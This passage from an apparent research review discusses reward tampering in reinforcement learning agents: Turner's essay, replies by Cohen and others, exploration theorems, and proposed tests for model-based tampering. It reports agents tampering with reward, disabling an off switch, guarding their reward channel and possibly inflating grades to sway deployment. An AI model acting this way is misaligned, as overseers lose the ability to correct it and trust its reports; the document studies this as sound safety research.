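In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) draws the opposite lesson from the fact that reward reinforces whatever led to it. He argues that this reinforcement does not by itself make an agent want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has never been reinforced for pressing it, and Turner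 asks why it would start.

Turner also objects to arguments from convergence theorems, because the theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A drug on the other side of the world might be intensely rewarding, but people who have never taken it do not travel there to get it. Turner adds that an AI would quickly destroy itself if it tried every action at least once in the real world, so real agents won't explore that thoroughly.

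A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Most of the agents that tampered in simulation used these methods, and their results support Turner's main claim about the mechanism. For example, REALab's agents ignored blocks that were too far away.

A model-free learner, however, has only one of the two protections the essay describes, which is that it may never come across the button. Turner also argues that an intelligent agent would refuse to press the button, because it would foresee that pressing would change its values and leave less rubbish in bins. This reasoning requires a model of the reward process and a self-model. A learner with neither has no basis for refusing the first time. Sarsa, for example, learned to avoid the whisky only after drinking it many times.

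Turner accepts that a learner might hit the reward button while exploring early in training, and that training would then make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Designers can do this only for buttons they recognise. It would work in REALab, where the designers knew where the blocks were. But nobody had thought of the yellow mold in NetHack as a reward button, and GenProg's developers did not know that a candidate program would delete the correct answers.

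Standard training methods also make the learner explore somewhat, whatever its estimates are. In a simulator that resets after every episode, even a disastrous action does no lasting harm, so the learner can try many things that would be reckless outside it. This is a good reply to Turner when tampering takes one or two actions, but a much weaker one when it takes a long, exact sequence.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also favours agents that seek red objects. This reply works as long as the agent doesn't tamper during training. Once tampering sometimes occurs and yields more reward than the task, high reward no longer always accompanies doing the task, and the updates reinforce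 tampering.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, even if nothing in it represents reward. REALab's standard agent comes close to this, since it gave up apples to increase the reward registered by the blocks. But it may have learned only to push blocks. If the researchers had disconnected the blocks and the agent had kept pushing them, it would have been following a cue that no longer produced reward. If it had instead kept choosing whatever did produce reward, that would have been evidence that it pursued reward more generally.

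Cohen's reply to Turner on Hear This Idea concerns much more capable agents. He doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. In his example, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar games and has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we say it "wants reward".

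*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also contrasts a simple learner, which associates reward with the actions people want, with a smarter agent that understands where its reward comes from. The paper compares the smarter agent to a trained grizzly bear that discovers the source of the fish its trainer hands out and loses interest in the tricks. The mere prospect of tampering later would give such an agent a reason to protect itself and deceive people now.

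That conclusion follows if the agent already pursues reward, a premise Turner disputes. An agent that cares about clean rooms could understand the source of its reward just as well and leave it alone. In a forum review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that agents are not by definition reward-seekers, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

A planning agent doesn't need to have tampered successfully before if its estimates already favour tampering. In the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one reader argued that a cleaning robot that plans with its current values would reject a plan to destroy its camera, because the plan leaves rubbish on the floor. Another replied that this depends on what those values are. If designers built the robot's value function from a language model such as GPT-3, it might give a high rating to a plan to type a command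 described as producing an amazing feeling. The robot could then act on that rating without ever having tried the command.

Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model changes an agent's initial computations in ways the essay did not analyse. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and reward buttons before reinforcement learning begins. The part of Turner's argument that assumes an agent has never encountered the idea of tampering is therefore weakest for these models.

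### Attempts that end the learning

Turner's remark that an agent would destroy itself if it tried everything has a mathematical counterpart. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents in worlds that never reset. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value still available to it. By this definition, an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal if nothing could do better from inside the trap.

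Such an agent can never permanently stop exploring. Suppose it stopped testing a course of action that was still possible. In another environment, identical up to that point, that course of action would later start to bring near-maximal reward. The agent would miss this reward, which contradicts the guarantee.

The theorem concerns any event that an agent could cause. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some probability $\varepsilon$. (This is a property of the world, unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of epsilon-greedy exploration.) If an agent tries that course $n$ times, the chance that the event has still not happened is at most

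$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance that the event has happened is at least 63% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 500. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for having lost the ability to destroy itself. They compare incapacitation to a hospital taking pens away from patients who might harm themselves.

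The same theorem applies if the event is successful tampering. A sufficiently thorough explorer will eventually tamper unless the opportunity disappears first, which may well happen because the agent has been destroyed. Thorough exploration therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will survive long enough to tamper, or that it will refrain from tampering if it does.

The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. Perfect tampering would violate it. An agent that had fixed its reward at the maximum, and knew that nothing could lower it, could stop exploring without losing anything. If the agent's control of the reward channel might fail, or yields a reward well below the maximum, the assumption can still hold, in which case the agent has to keep exploring.

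The theorem also doesn't cover the learners in the experiments. The agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all these environments, by either a strong or a weaker definition, are elaborate designs that maintain beliefs about which environment they are in. One of them, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded, but leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could be. These agents have models, so the theorem is mainly a warning about the risks of thorough exploration.

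Epsilon-greedy exploration has no such guarantee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of an exploration rate that falls as $1/t$, in an environment where some of the world's workings can be discovered only at increasingly rare moments. If these moments come at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected total number of exploratory actions at those steps is at most 1, however long the agent runs. The agent could easily miss a tampering opportunity that appeared only at those steps.

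A learner with a fixed exploration rate faces a simpler version of the same danger. In the four-action example, each non-greedy action has a probability of 0.025. Suppose one sequence of three non-greedy actions tampers with the reward and one sequence of two destroys the learner. If the learner has as many chances to start one sequence as the other, it has about a 2.4% chance of tampering before it is destroyed.

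Shutdown has a similar effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner in that example had to find the loophole five times to form the habit. If its designers have a 30% chance of noticing each find, and respond by ending the run and closing the loophole, the learner has a 17% chance of forming the habit. If one find is enough, the chance is 70%. An agent that plans does not need this practice, although its plan may fail if its model is wrong.

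This protection disappears if training happens in a simulator where destruction and shutdown aren't permanent. The learner can then practise tampering as often as exploration allows, and may continue tampering once deployed in a world without resets.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the frequency falls to zero over time. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. With a mentor who never tampers, the agent would also avoid the accidental tampering from which a model-free learner learns to tamper.

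### What a model adds

With a model of the reward process, an agent can tamper successfully on its first attempt. Exploration can't explain a deliberate first attempt, because nothing has reinforced the act yet. To show that a model was responsible, researchers would need a complete training record with no earlier success, an agent that went to the reward channel more directly than chance would allow, and a control in which the same object had no effect on reward. The language models that walked to the bucket in the tomato world don't pass this test, since they saw no rewards.

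A language model might also tamper because it is imitating stories about AI systems that do so. Telling some copies of the model that tampering will raise their reward, and others that it won't, would help to distinguish imitation from tampering based on a prediction of higher reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring reward-seeking. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if the grades did not affect its reward. Researchers could test for this by varying what the model believes the grades are for.

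Foresight is harder to distinguish from experience if the training program has a model and the policy does not. Cohen points out that a program can use a learned model of the world to generate imaginary experience and train a policy on it. Human evolution could not do this, he says, and has not yet had time to adapt people's behaviour to sperm banks. A policy trained on imaginary experience could tamper at its first real opportunity because it had already done so in many imagined episodes. Researchers would therefore have to search the imagined episodes, as well as the real ones, for earlier successful tampering.

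A model also lets an agent use a channel it has never tried. An agent that understands that a program counts objects in a camera's picture could cover the lens, or edit the count if the lens were protected. A learner that has only been reinforced for covering the lens would have to discover from scratch that it could edit the count.

Penalties show the same contrast. Metoyer's penalty for pressing the reset button was enough to stop agents from pressing it often. In the interview, Cohen considers showing an agent examples of a covered camera and pressing a button to mark the rewards as invalid. An agent that forms hypotheses about its reward could conclude that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses that button, so it would still have a reason to interfere with the camera whenever nobody pressed it.

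Researchers could test whether tampering transfers by training an agent to tamper through one channel, then blocking it and opening another that works differently. The new channel should not look like the old one, since a neural network may respond to it just because of the resemblance. They could also add a decoy that looks like the old channel but has no effect on reward. An agent that went to the decoy would be generalising from appearance. If it went straight to the working channel instead, it would probably have some model of what the two channels had in common. Researchers could run an untrained agent as well, to measure how long it takes to find the new channel by chance.

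A model's advantage over trial and error grows with the number of steps that bring no reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making specific sequences of moves. If such a sequence took 30 inputs, each chosen from ten options, random play would need about $10^{30}$ attempts. Someone who understood the program could work out the sequence, even though no single input brings a reward by itself.

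Random exploration would be a poor explanation if longer sequences barely increased the time to the first success, unlike in the four-action example. But near misses, useful skills from the honest task and exploration bonuses can all shorten that time without a model of the reward process, and some of them probably did in Camera Dropbox. In a cleaner test, the agent would first see separately, without reward, that a box blocks a camera and that an unblocked camera ends the episode. Experimenters would then check whether the agent blocks the camera the first time a second delivery becomes valuable.

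An agent with a model can protect its reward channel against threats it has never experienced. Model-free learners can learn to protect their reward against threats they have experienced, as A2C did when it learned to disable its off switch. Everitt and colleagues note earlier analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa may naturally account for how a changed reward function would alter their later behaviour, while Q-learning may ignore this.

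Evidence of foresight would therefore have to involve a threat the agent had not met in training. Suppose an agent has raised its reward by moving a block, and nobody ever put a block back during its training. If the agent barred the door after learning that someone was coming to put the block back, but did not bar it against a visitor with another purpose, reinforcement of past behaviour would be an unlikely explanation. A learner without a model of the reward process would probably let the person in, lose the extra reward and then push the block again.
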